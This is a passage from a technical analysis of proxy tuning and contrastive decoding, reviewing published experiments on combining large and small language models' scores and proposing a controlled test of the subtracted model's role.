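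The trigram pair did better than the Llama pairs at stopping the model from reproducing the articles word for word, but slightly worse at removing the model's ability to answer questions about them. It succeeded mostly on questions worded much like the articles. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), a later paper on the method, reports that trigrams failed almost entirely on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. It concludes that trigrams are mainly useful for removing verbatim text.

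Pooling does not plausibly explain the success on verbatim text. A trigram model can add little to a large model's writing, and adding K's scores alone at a weight between 5 and 30 would push the output towards common three-token phrases. Subtracting F's scores prevents this wherever the two trigram models agree, because their scores cancel and L alone determines the output. They disagree most on phrases that appear only in the text to forget. The version that bans tokens uses K only to measure its difference from F.

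Another of Merchant and Levy's experiments suggests how well the cancellation can work. They used a pair of 4B models with an α of 2 to make Gemma-3 27B forget company takeovers. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell only from 77.94% to 77.58%. Without the subtraction, the same α would have given the 4B model twice the weight of the 27B model. Banning the 250 most divergent tokens instead lowered the score to 75.09%.

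As in *DExperts*, the subtracted model, F, learned the text that the method is supposed to suppress, so removing F would remove the only model that identifies what to forget. Merchant and Levy compared their method with other unlearning techniques but did not test adding K without subtracting F. That test would almost certainly fail, but the failure would be weak evidence about whether a chat model needs S.

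Merchant and Levy also describe a case in which the cancellation fails. Suppose the large model is writing a numbered list of stocks and has just produced "1." If one small model predicts a company name next and the other predicts a ticker symbol, the difference between their predictions reflects formatting instead of what either learned about the companies. Merchant and Levy warn that this can make the output unstable, and they had to retune their 4B models to follow instructions in the same way as the 27B model.

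### Small models from another domain

Shen and colleagues kept the large model the same and changed the small pair. Their L was Llemma-34B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. One pair was Llemma-7B before and after tuning on the task. The other was Llama-2 7B, which has had only general pretraining, before and after the same tuning. The last row shows their switching system, Co-LLM, with Llemma-34B in place of Llama-2 70B.

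| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-34B alone | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Guide from Llama-2 7B, alone | 34.5 | 7.6 |
| Llemma-34B steered by the Llama-2 pair | 30.0 | 20.9 |
| Guide from Llemma-7B, alone | 43.5 | 23.5 |
| Llemma-34B steered by the Llemma pair | 58.5 | 23.7 |
| Co-LLM, Llama-2 7B with Llemma-34B | 43.5 | 24.5 |

On GSM8K, the matched pair beats the mismatched one by 28.5 points. Shen and colleagues conclude that proxy tuning works well only when all three models had the same mix of pretraining data, because the method assumes that tuning would change the large model as it changed the small one. The tuning-difference view predicts problems with the mismatched pair for another reason. S should cancel the preferences it shares with L, but here S is Llama-2 7B, which never had Llemma's mathematical training. Subtracting it leaves Llemma's habits of mathematical writing in the sum,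 even where the guide learned to write differently.

But changing the pair changed G as well as S. The Llemma guide alone scores 9 points higher than the Llama-2 guide on GSM8K, so the pooling view also predicts that it will do better in combination. That 9-point advantage would have to grow to 28.5 points to explain the whole gap, which seems like a lot, but ensemble theory doesn't rule it out. The two guides probably also differ in how much their mistakes overlap with Llemma-34B's. To separate these effects, Shen and colleagues would have needed to combine each guide with Llemma-34B without subtracting anything.

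The MATH results do not fit their conclusion. The mismatched pair scored 20.9%, nearly three times the score of either its guide or Llemma-34B alone. The matched pair scored 23.7%, but the difference between the pairs is within sampling error for 750 problems. The mismatched pair also improved on its own guide by 13.3 points, compared with 0.2 points for the matched pair.

Regrouping the formula as G + (L − S) explains this. In the mismatched case, L − S is the difference between a large maths model and a small general one, so it includes the effect of mathematical training that the guide lacks. In the matched case, the guide already has that training, and L − S adds only the effect of size. A mismatch between L and S can therefore help when it supplies something the guide lacks.

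This does not explain the GSM8K result. The extra mathematical training should have helped there too, but the mismatched combination scored 4.5 points below its guide. That shortfall is about one standard error with 200 problems, so the safest reading is that steering with the mismatched pair made no clear difference. GSM8K consists of simple word problems, where advanced mathematical training may matter less than a consistent, familiar way of writing out the steps.

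Co-LLM uses the same large model and a guide from the same Llama-2 starting point, but subtracts nothing. It beats the mismatched proxy tuning by 13.5 points on GSM8K, almost three standard errors, and by 3.6 on MATH. When all the models came from the Llama-2 family, proxy tuning had scored higher than Co-LLM on both tests. The reversal suggests that subtracting a poorly matched S can do more harm than good. But Co-LLM also learns when to switch between models, so the two methods differ in how they combine models as well as in whether they subtract one.

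The same experiment with biomedical questions gives a similar picture. Here L is Meditron-70B, a model with extra medical pretraining.

| | Single facts | Lists | Yes or no | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B alone | 17.2 | 16.1 | 80.2 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Guide from Llama-2 7B, alone | 23.7 | 13.8 | 76.5 | 18.1 | 33.0 |
| Steered by the Llama-2 pair | 26.9 | 10.7 | 80.2 | 7.3 | 31.3 |
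| Steered by the Meditron pair | 26.9 | 23.5 | 82.7 | 11.0 | 35.6 |
| Co-LLM, Llama-2 7B with Meditron-70B | 21.5 | 18.6 | 81.5 | 20.6 | 35.6 |

On average, the mismatched combination does worse than either the guide or Meditron-70B alone. Most of the loss comes from summaries, where the score measures how many word pairs the answer shares with a reference text. If the combination had matched its guide on summaries, its average would have been 34.0, above both models' averages. On questions that need a single fact, the mismatched combination does exactly as well as the matched one.

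Even the matched pair did badly on summaries, scoring 11.0, while Meditron-70B alone scored 21.1. When Shen and colleagues steered Llama-2 70B with its own 7B pair, it scored 21.3 on summaries. So something about the Meditron combinations harms longer answers in particular, and a poorly matched S cannot be the whole cause.

### Small models from another family

Other experiments steered a large model with a pair of small models unrelated to it, and these mostly succeeded. Hayase and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as L and steered it with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo-2 1B, an Allen Institute for AI model with different training data and a different vocabulary. They combined the three models' scores byte by byte.

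| | Llama 3.1 8B alone | OLMo-2 1B guide alone | Proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions, win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The gains on GSM8K and MMLU exceed 20 points over the better single model, so S does not need to be a smaller sibling of L. The gains may depend on Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 both having been trained on broad collections of text. Their untuned versions could then share the tendency that instruction tuning removes, to continue a prompt as if it were a web page instead of answering it. Llemma and Meditron had further training on specialized text, so a general S was a worse match for them.

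The subtraction seems likely to help on MMLU. The prompt contained no worked examples, and Llama 3.1 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because its reasoning often failed to produce a usable answer. If Llama 3.1 assigns a high probability to the wrong kind of response, an ensemble may be unable to offset it.

GSM8K is different because the prompt contained five worked examples and Llama 3.1 could already do the task in the right format. Two models with similar scores and different training data are also good candidates for pooling. On AlpacaEval 2, adding the larger model to the guide did not improve the judge's ratings.

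Hayase and colleagues could have run an ensemble control by averaging Llama 3.1 with the OLMo-2 guide, but they did not. In a separate experiment, they averaged the byte probabilities of three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The average beat the best single model on five of seven tasks, by at most 3 points. Proxy tuning gained far more, but none of the three models had been instruction-tuned, so averaging them could not add the effects of instruction tuning.

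Zhang and colleagues crossed model families in the same way in an earlier version of their paper, using a 1.5B Qwen guide to steer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already follows instructions but gives fairly short solutions. On AMC 2023, the Llama model scored 53.8% alone, the guide 51.6%, and the combination 55.8%. Training the guide further on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the guide and Qwen2.5-32B raised the combination's score to 59.3%.

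With 40 problems, the 2-point gain could easily be chance. The change in length is more informative, with the average solution growing from 2,400 tokens to 3,200. The solutions also began to include the kind of self-correction typical of the guide, whose own solutions averaged 5,100 tokens. In the paper's later version, Zhang and colleagues also steered OLMo-2 and EXAONE models with 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose for every model, by up to 25.9 points for EXAONE.

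None of these tests includes a condition without the subtraction. Zhang and colleagues varied the guide's training and size, the steering strength, and the number of tokens L generates before steering begins, but they kept S in the formula throughout.

The subtraction may also help across model families partly because it cancels errors in token matching. Zhang and colleagues matched Llama and Qwen tokens by spelling, and some of the matches are bound to be wrong. If a rare Llama token is matched with a common Qwen one, an ensemble would add the common token's high score to the rare token, whereas proxy tuning would add only the change in that score from tuning, which is often close to zero. Byte-level prediction would not need the subtraction for this purpose.

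### Code, where the guide did better alone

In Liu and colleagues' programming experiments, the small models had the same origin as the large one, but the guide had changed far more than a chat model does. The guide was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which is Llama-2 7B with further training on general code and on Python. The subtracted model was plain Llama-2 7B. The scores measure how often at least one of ten attempts solved a problem.

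| | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guide alone (7B) | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2 13B alone | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2 13B, proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B model trained directly on code | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| Llama-2 70B alone | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| Llama-2 70B, proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B model trained directly on code | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Proxy tuning improved both large models, but the guide alone did better than proxy tuning in three of the four cases. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that L − S adds nothing useful to a guide already specialised in code. They contrast this with instruction following, where a bigger general model usually adds knowledge.

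The CodexEval result at 13B fits that explanation, since a shortfall of 3.2 points is only about five problems. The result on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems, fits less well. The 13B combination scored 10.8 points below the guide there, too large a loss to be chance. If L − S had added nothing, the score would have stayed near the guide's 53.6%, so the correction made the guide worse on these problems.

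The Llemma results partly test the idea that the larger model's pretraining was too general. Both L and S in the Llemma pair had extra mathematical training, so L − S reflected the benefit of size within the specialised domain. Adding this difference to the guide raised its score by 15 points on GSM8K but by almost nothing on MATH. Specialising both models can therefore make the correction valuable, but does not guarantee that it will be.

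The code results count against the tuning-difference view's assumption that a small model's changes suit a larger one. At 13B, proxy tuning recovered 71% of the gain from training the large model directly on code, as measured on CodexEval, and 54% on DS-1000. At 70B, it recovered only 32% and 28%. Learning to program involves a great deal of new knowledge, and a 70B model would presumably learn more of it than a 7B model can. The view could still hold for tuning that mostly changes style or approach, but G − S would then be a poor substitute for specialised training.

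The pooling view predicts the overall pattern quite well. When one model is much better than the other, an equal combination tends to score between them, and three of the four proxy-tuned scores fall in that range. The exception is CodexEval at 70B, where L and G are closest in ability and the combination beats both.

But that pattern comes from a formula that includes the subtraction, and a plain ensemble might have done worse. Llama-2 13B and 7B are similar models, so much of what they predict should cancel in L − S, and the guide should largely determine the output. Without S, the 13B model's full scores would count as much as the guide's, even though it solves only half as many CodexEval problems. Lowering the weight on L would limit the damage, as it did for Ormazabal and colleagues on the Enron emails.

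## Contrastive decoding, where neither model has been tuned

The correction L − S, which did little for the code guide, is the core of contrastive decoding. The method uses no guide and applies the correction to the large model itself. Removing S therefore leaves only the large model and the plausibility mask, whereas removing it from L + G − S leaves an ensemble of L and G. To get an ensemble in contrastive decoding, we would have to add the amateur, S, instead of subtracting it.

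### From contrast to ensemble in one formula

The score that O'Brien and Lewis use, (1 + β)L − βS, covers all of these cases.

| β | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5L − 0.5S | Contrastive decoding |
| 0 | L | Larger model alone |
| −0.5 | 0.5L + 0.5S | Averaged logit ensemble |
| −1 | S | Amateur alone |

Any β above zero gives a contrast, and a β between −1 and 0 gives a weighted average. The two weights always add up to one, so setting β to zero, unlike dropping S from proxy tuning, does not make sampling less random.

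### The contrast as a step towards a larger model

In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) suggest why a positive β might help. Models from one family learn from the same text, so they differ mainly in size. If a token's logit is higher in the large model than in the small one, it would probably be higher still in a larger model.

They prove that contrastive decoding makes this extrapolation exactly if every token's logit follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The line passes through S and L. Going past L by β times the distance between them gives L + β(L − S), which is the score above. The size of the hypothetical model is

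s_H = s_L · (s_L / s_S)^β

where s_L and s_S are the sizes of the real ones. With a 65B model, a 1.5B amateur and β at 0.5, this comes to about 430 billion parameters. With β at −0.5 it comes to about 10 billion, so an ensemble of two untuned models should behave like a model of intermediate size, worse than the larger one. That fits the control in "CombLM", where averaging the large model with the untuned small one raised perplexity, although Ormazabal and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of logits.

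The straight line is a strong assumption, and Chang and colleagues show where it fails. In their example, the clues in a question about flying animals point to "Bees". Both models give "Bees" a high probability, but only the larger one also gives a noticeable probability to "Invertebrates", a worse answer because many invertebrates cannot fly. These invented probabilities illustrate the effect.

| | Bees | Invertebrates | Other answers |
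|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Averaged ensemble, β = −0.5 | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| Larger model alone, β = 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Contrast, β = 0.5 | 32% | 58% | 10% |
| Contrast, β = 1 | 15% | 81% | 4% |

The mask does not help, because 30% is far above a tenth of 50%. Chang and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness". To fix it, they retrain the amateur so that the combined probabilities follow curves that level off as models grow. They tested this on Pythia 6.9B with a 70-million-parameter amateur, measuring perplexity on the correct answers (lower is better).

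| | Pythia 6.9B | Contrastive decoding | Retrained amateur | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| QASC (science), facts supplied | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| ARC (science) | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| SocialIQA | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.38 | 7.90 |

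The QASC rows support their diagnosis. The questions are easier when the relevant facts are supplied, and in that setting the ordinary contrast gains almost nothing while the retrained amateur gains a lot. The table overstates the gains from both methods, because Chang and colleagues report results at the best strength for each test. On CommonsenseQA, the contrast cut perplexity by a quarter but raised accuracy only from 65.8% to 67.1%. Much of the perplexity improvement may come from changing how confident the model is rather than which answer it prefers.

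### The original ablations

Li and colleagues had language models continue passages of news, Wikipedia and fiction. Their main automatic measure was MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with human-written ones and has a maximum score of 1. These scores are for Wikipedia, with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL as the larger model and the smallest GPT-2 as the amateur.

| | MAUVE |
|---|---|
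| Contrastive decoding, searching for the best-scoring text | 0.92 |
| Contrastive decoding, sampling | 0.85 |
| Contrastive decoding without the mask | 0.01 |
| Larger model alone, greedy | 0.05 |
| Larger model alone, nucleus sampling | 0.87 |

Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens that together hold a fixed share of the probability, here 95%. Without the mask, contrastive decoding produces nonsense, with a perplexity of about 200,000. An appendix table lists scores of 0.88 to 0.93 for the same ablation, but they all match the row above, which is for a different ablation, so this looks like a copying error.

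The subtraction is essential when the method searches for the highest-scoring text. Greedy decoding from the larger model alone gets stuck in repetitive loops. Flattening the smaller amateur model's probabilities gradually removes the contrast, and the repetition returns. The comparison with greedy decoding does not fully isolate the effect of the subtraction, because the contrastive search kept five candidate texts at a time and greedy decoding kept one.

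Sampling from the larger model alone also avoids loops, and it needs no second model. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrastive scores, MAUVE was 0.89 for news, 0.85 for Wikipedia and 0.92 for fiction. Nucleus sampling from the larger model alone scored 0.90, 0.87 and 0.91. The contrast kept the text closer to the topic of the prompt but did not improve MAUVE overall. Li and colleagues did not report sampling from the larger model with only the mask, which would have separated the effect of the mask from that of the subtraction.

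Of the pairings tested, the largest model with the smallest amateur worked best, and replacing the larger model with the smaller one gave worse text. A trigram model scored only 0.73 as the amateur. In divergence decoding, a pair of trigram models worked on verbatim text because their shared errors cancelled, but here there is only one trigram model, so nothing cancels its errors.

Using the same model in both roles produced highly repetitive text. This is not quite a test of removing the contrast, because in the original score, L − S, two identical models given the same input cancel completely, leaving no way to rank the tokens that pass the mask. In the later score, (1 + β)L − βS, the same setup leaves the larger model's own ranking.

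MAUVE may be a poor guide to what readers prefer. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which despite its name uses one model and penalises tokens whose internal representations resemble those of earlier tokens. Contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE score on Wikipedia text, 0.91 to 0.78, but human graders preferred contrastive search by about two to one in all three kinds of text tested. If the main benefit of subtracting an amateur is less repetition, penalising repetition directly may work better.

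### Gains and losses in reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis ran a much cleaner ablation. They used Meta's first LLaMA models, a 1.5B amateur, the original one-tenth mask, and prompts with eight worked solutions. With greedy decoding, the mask has no effect when β is zero, because the top token always passes it, so the first row below is the same system without the subtraction. Scores are the percentage of GSM8K problems answered correctly, with one column for each size of the larger model.

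| Strength β | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no subtraction) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

Subtracting the amateur at a strength (β) of 0.25 or 0.5 improved all four models. At 65B the gain was 6 or 7 points, at least three standard errors on a test of 1,319 problems. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 turned the gain into a loss.

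The results on other tests were mixed. These are for the 65B model with β at 0.5.

| Test | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| StrategyQA | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |
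| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| Bare arithmetic | 58.4 | 57.6 |

The smaller LLaMA models lost more on CommonsenseQA, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The losses on factual recall don't fit the extrapolation account well, because a real 430B model should recall more facts than a 65B one, and a method that imitated it should therefore score higher on TriviaQA, not lower. Obvious blindness could explain the drop, since many trivia answers are common enough for the amateur to predict too.

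O'Brien and Lewis found one systematic change in the solutions, which was that contrastive decoding copied fewer words from the question. Small models tend to repeat the question instead of working on it, so subtracting one discourages copying. Contrastive decoding gave no consistent benefit when the worked examples in the prompt omitted their reasoning steps.

They also tested the mask alone, sampling several solutions per problem and taking the most common answer. With one solution, the mask helped because it brought sampling closer to greedy decoding. With more solutions, it gave no benefit, whereas the full method with 20 solutions raised GSM8K accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. The mask therefore cannot be the main source of the gain in this setting.

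Using a fully trained 7B model as the amateur lowered the 65B model's score slightly, from 51.0% to 49.9%. Using a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through the same 7B model's training raised the score from 51.0% to 57.0%. A good amateur seems to be one that lacks the skill being tested, either because it is small or because its training is incomplete.

### A replication with a larger amateur

Shen and colleagues used contrastive decoding as a baseline for Co-LLM, with the same mask and β set to 0.5. The larger model was untuned Llama-2 70B. Subtracting the amateur lowered its score from 13.5% to 11.5% on GSM8K, from 2.1% to 1.3% on MATH, and from 30.8 to 27.5 on the biomedical questions in BioASQ.

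The drops on the maths tests are small and could be chance. Two points on GSM8K is four of the 200 problems, and 0.8 points on MATH is six of 750. The failure to reproduce the gains matters more, and the two set-ups differ enough to explain it. Meta never released the 1.5B amateur, so Shen and colleagues used the 7B model, which had already failed to help in O'Brien and Lewis's experiment. They also gave at most one worked example instead of eight. LLaMA-65B happened to score the same 13.5% on GSM8K when O'Brien and Lewis left out the reasoning steps, and the contrast did not help consistently in that condition either.

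The replication is consistent with the original gains, but it shows that they depend on narrow conditions. The larger model must already be able to solve the problems in the format the prompt requires, and the amateur must be clearly worse at this.

### The mask as a rival explanation

The mask is a useful sampling method even without the subtraction. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) presents the same rule under the name min-p sampling and explains that a relative cutoff makes sense because it leaves few candidates when the model's probability is concentrated on a few tokens and many when it is spread out. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for cutting off unlikely tokens. If a model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a fixed factor, a high enough cutoff removes every token that should never occur.

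So when a paper compares contrastive decoding with plain sampling, the mask could account for the gain. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested this in models that answer questions about images. Contrastive methods in this field aim to stop a model from describing objects that are not in the image. They subtract the scores that the same model produces when given an image with added noise (visual contrastive decoding), a misleading instruction (instruction contrastive decoding), or only the least informative parts of the image (self-introspective decoding).

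The main benchmark, POPE, consists of questions about whether an object is in a picture, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Yin and colleagues sampled answers from three models on three sets of questions and applied the mask with and without the subtraction. Averaging their nine results gives these gains over plain sampling.

| | Average gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding, with mask | 2.0 |
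| Self-introspective decoding, with mask | 1.2 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding, with mask | 0.9 |
| Mask alone | 1.4 |

In one of their examples, a model gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The cutoff is 9.12%, so the mask removes "Yes" and the answer is always right.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the mask accounts for nearly all of the gains. That is true of two of the methods, but visual contrastive decoding beat the mask alone in all nine comparisons, though by only 0.6 points on average. Using greedy decoding, where the mask makes no difference to the uncontrasted model, they also found a separate side effect of the subtraction, which mostly pushed answers towards "Yes". This raised accuracy on the many sets of questions where the models said "No" too often. By their account, it should not have helped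 in the mask test, where the models' answers were already fairly balanced. To check whether a push towards "Yes" is enough to raise accuracy, they added two controls unrelated to hallucination. One asked the model to answer yes if possible, and the other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. These are accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 7B on one set of images.

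| | Random objects | Popular objects | Misleading objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| Request to answer yes | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Close calls changed to "Yes" | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

Changing nearly tied answers to "Yes" did better than contrastive decoding in every column. On images where the model already answered "Yes" too often, contrastive decoding lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

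*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism to image captions. The table gives the percentage of captions for 500 images that mention an object missing from the image.

| | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding, with mask | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
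| Self-introspective decoding, with mask | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Mask alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best throughout, and the mask alone beat the contrast in five of six comparisons. Bendre and colleagues then kept the mask but replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size. With LLaVA, this lowered the error rate of visual contrastive decoding from 57.2% to 51.4% and left self-introspective decoding almost unchanged. The noise scored 2 points better than the mask alone, presumably by chance, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

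On POPE, they replaced the contrast with one constant, added to the score for "Yes" on every question. The best constant gave 86.9%, better than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods. They chose that constant using the same 9,000 questions, which biases the comparison in its favour, but fitting a single number to that many questions allows little overfitting.

These results are strong evidence against the contrast in vision-language models, but they are less informative about subtracting a smaller language model. A model given a noisy image has the same language skills as the original, and Bendre and colleagues found that it retains much of the information about which objects are present. That information largely cancels in the subtraction. O'Brien and Lewis's amateur, by contrast, was worse at reasoning, and they measured their main gains against greedy decoding, where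 neither the mask nor a constant push towards one answer plausibly explains the gains.

In a text-only comparison, Chang and colleagues kept the filter and removed the contrast. They continued Wikipedia sentences by sampling from the 20 most likely tokens, cut further to those holding 80% of the probability. For Pythia 6.9B, adding the contrast slightly lowered the share of names absent from the relevant Wikipedia pages, from 43.3% to 42.2%, and raised the share of distinct word pairs from 29.7% to 48.6%. But the share of sentences that those pages support fell from 5.4% to 3.5%. Combining the contrast with a stricter 60% filter improved all three measures over the original. For OPT-6.7B, the contrast increased variety but did not clearly improve accuracy. The subtraction can therefore add something that filtering does not, depending on the model family.

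### Newer uses in text

Recent text-only work mostly changes what the method subtracts. In *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025) subtract several amateurs at once, arguing that one small model shows only some of the faults worth removing. They report better fluency, coherence and diversity than with a single amateur.

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered the opposite problem, too much suppression. They use a large model to rewrite toxic text while keeping its meaning, and subtract a small model trained on toxic text. They argue that ordinary contrastive decoding also suppresses tokens that carry useful information, which can make the rewritten text incoherent. Their version lowers the scores of only those tokens that the toxic model scores highest relative to the large one.

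*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) comes closer to proxy tuning. It contrasts the tuned and untuned versions of the same model to write training examples for other models, with the stated aim of separating the ability to follow instructions from knowledge gained in pretraining. The difference is G − S, as in proxy tuning, but the method adds it to the tuned model itself, which exaggerates the effects of tuning instead of transferring them to a larger model.

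### What carries over to proxy tuning

Proxy tuning has no mask and its main tests used greedy decoding, so the mask cannot explain its original results. The push towards one answer is more relevant, because subtracting S could favour "Yes", or the letter C, on every question and raise or lower a score without improving any judgement. This might explain proxy tuning's near-chance scores with Gemma-2 on two yes-or-no tests, and counting how often each answer appeared would help to check.

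The advice to choose a weak amateur does not apply to proxy tuning. In contrastive decoding the amateur can be any model that shows the faults to remove, but in proxy tuning S has to match the guide as it was before tuning, because S is subtracted to cancel what the guide learned in pretraining. A much weaker S would leave most of what the guide learned in pretraining in the sum.

Shen and colleagues' scores show how much results from the two methods can differ. Both methods used Llama-2 70B as L and Llama-2 7B as S, so the correction L − S came from the same two models.

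| | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model, L | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 |
| Contrastive decoding, L + 0.5(L − S) | 11.5 | 1.3 | 27.5 |
| Guide, G | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| Proxy tuning, G + (L − S) | 52.5 | 17.3 | 38.1 |

The correction did not improve the large model but added 18 points to the guide's score on GSM8K. This is probably because it gives the guide the predictions of a 70B model, while the large model already has those and gains only the subtraction of S. A plain ensemble of L and G would also give the guide those predictions. Contrastive decoding can show whether subtracting a small model improves a large one, but not whether G + L − S is better than G + L.

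## How to test the subtracted term fairly

The published comparisons all change something else along with the subtraction. A test that changed only the subtraction would need no new models or question sets. Every version of the system, or arm, would use the same large model, guide, prompts and questions, and the main arms would choose the next token from

softmax(L + αG − γS)

Here α is the weight on the guide and γ is the weight on the subtracted model. Setting γ to zero gives the logit ensemble, and setting γ equal to α gives proxy tuning at strength α.

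### Why the subtraction needs its own weight

Writing G as S + D, where D is the tuning difference, gives

L + αG − γS = L + αD + (α − γ)S

so γ controls how much of the small model's pretraining stays in the sum. At γ = 0 the guide's whole copy stays, and at γ = α it cancels. Above α, the formula penalises whatever S prefers, much as contrastive decoding does. In case B of the first birthplace example, where both ensembles answered "1955", raising γ with α fixed at 1 changes the answer to "Paris" once γ passes about 0.51.

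Published sweeps vary other quantities. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.2 to 2.0 in L + α(G − S). Truthfulness rose throughout, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because a stronger tuning effect makes the model decline more questions. But G and S have equal and opposite weights at every α, so the sweep changes only the weight on their difference, D. A plain ensemble, L + αG, could well show the same trade-off, since raising α moves it towards the cautious guide.

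*On Giant's Shoulders* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) chooses the strength separately for each token. It tries values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one that changes the large model's predictions about as much as tuning changed the small model's, measured by KL divergence in both directions. This did better than fixed strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but it also scales G − S as a unit.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, apply the weight α to the other difference, giving G + α(L − S). Changing α changes how much of S is left over, but it also changes the weight on L by the same amount.

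| Formula | Weight on L | Weight on D | Leftover S |
|---|---|---|---|
| L + α(G − S) | 1 | α | 0 |
| G + α(L − S) | α | 1 | 1 − α |
| L + αG − γS | 1 | α | α − γ |

Only the last formula can change the leftover S while the other two weights stay fixed.

### The arms and what each explanation predicts

The test needs six arms. The last one subtracts U, a small untuned model unrelated to the guide.

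| Arm | Tuning-difference view | Pooling view |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | Has the knowledge, often answers in the wrong form | The same |
| Guide alone | Answers in the right form, knows less | The same |
| Logit ensemble, L + αG | Below proxy tuning | Above both single models, level with proxy tuning |
| Probability ensemble | Below proxy tuning | Above both single models, level with proxy tuning |
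| Proxy tuning, L + αG − αS | Highest | No higher than the better ensemble |
| Unrelated subtraction, L + αG − αU | Below proxy tuning | No higher than the better ensemble |

The test includes the two single models because a combination that performs worse than its own guide has little practical use, whatever its formula. The probability ensemble shows how much the results depend on the pooling rule. Fei and colleagues' comparison could not separate the effect of the pooling rule from that of the subtraction.

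Subtracting U leaves D plus the difference between two small pretrained models, since G − U = D + (S − U). If S and U learned much the same things, that difference is small and U should work almost as well as S. If they tie and both beat the ensemble, the result would suggest that the subtraction removes tendencies common to small models, and that the subtracted model need not be the guide's exact ancestor. The tie would not support pooling.

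For a Llama-2 guide, U could be TinyLlama-1.1B, which shares Llama-2's vocabulary and was one of the small models Fan and colleagues used. But it is much smaller than the usual 7B model, so U's size would change along with its ancestry. With the byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues, U could come from any family and still be the same size as S, as long as every arm ran on bytes.

Sweeping γ gives information that testing only the endpoints does not. If the tuning-difference view is right, accuracy should rise from γ = 0 and peak near γ = α, where the leftover S disappears. If the pooling view is right, accuracy should stay flat or fall as γ increases. A peak between 0 and α would mean that some of the double counting does harm but S still contributes useful evidence. If accuracy kept rising well beyond α, the benefit would look more like that of contrastive decoding, which comes from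 penalising a weak model.

The test should include both bare instructions, where subtraction should help most, and prompts with worked examples. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-2 chat models struggled to follow the format of worked examples. A guide tuned on the task itself, with worked examples in its training prompts, would avoid that problem.

### Sharpness

The weights in the formula add up to 1 + α − γ, so removing the subtraction also makes the output more concentrated. Suppose all three models assign probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three tokens. With α at 1, proxy tuning returns those same probabilities, but the logit ensemble squares and rescales them, giving 78%, 20% and 2%.

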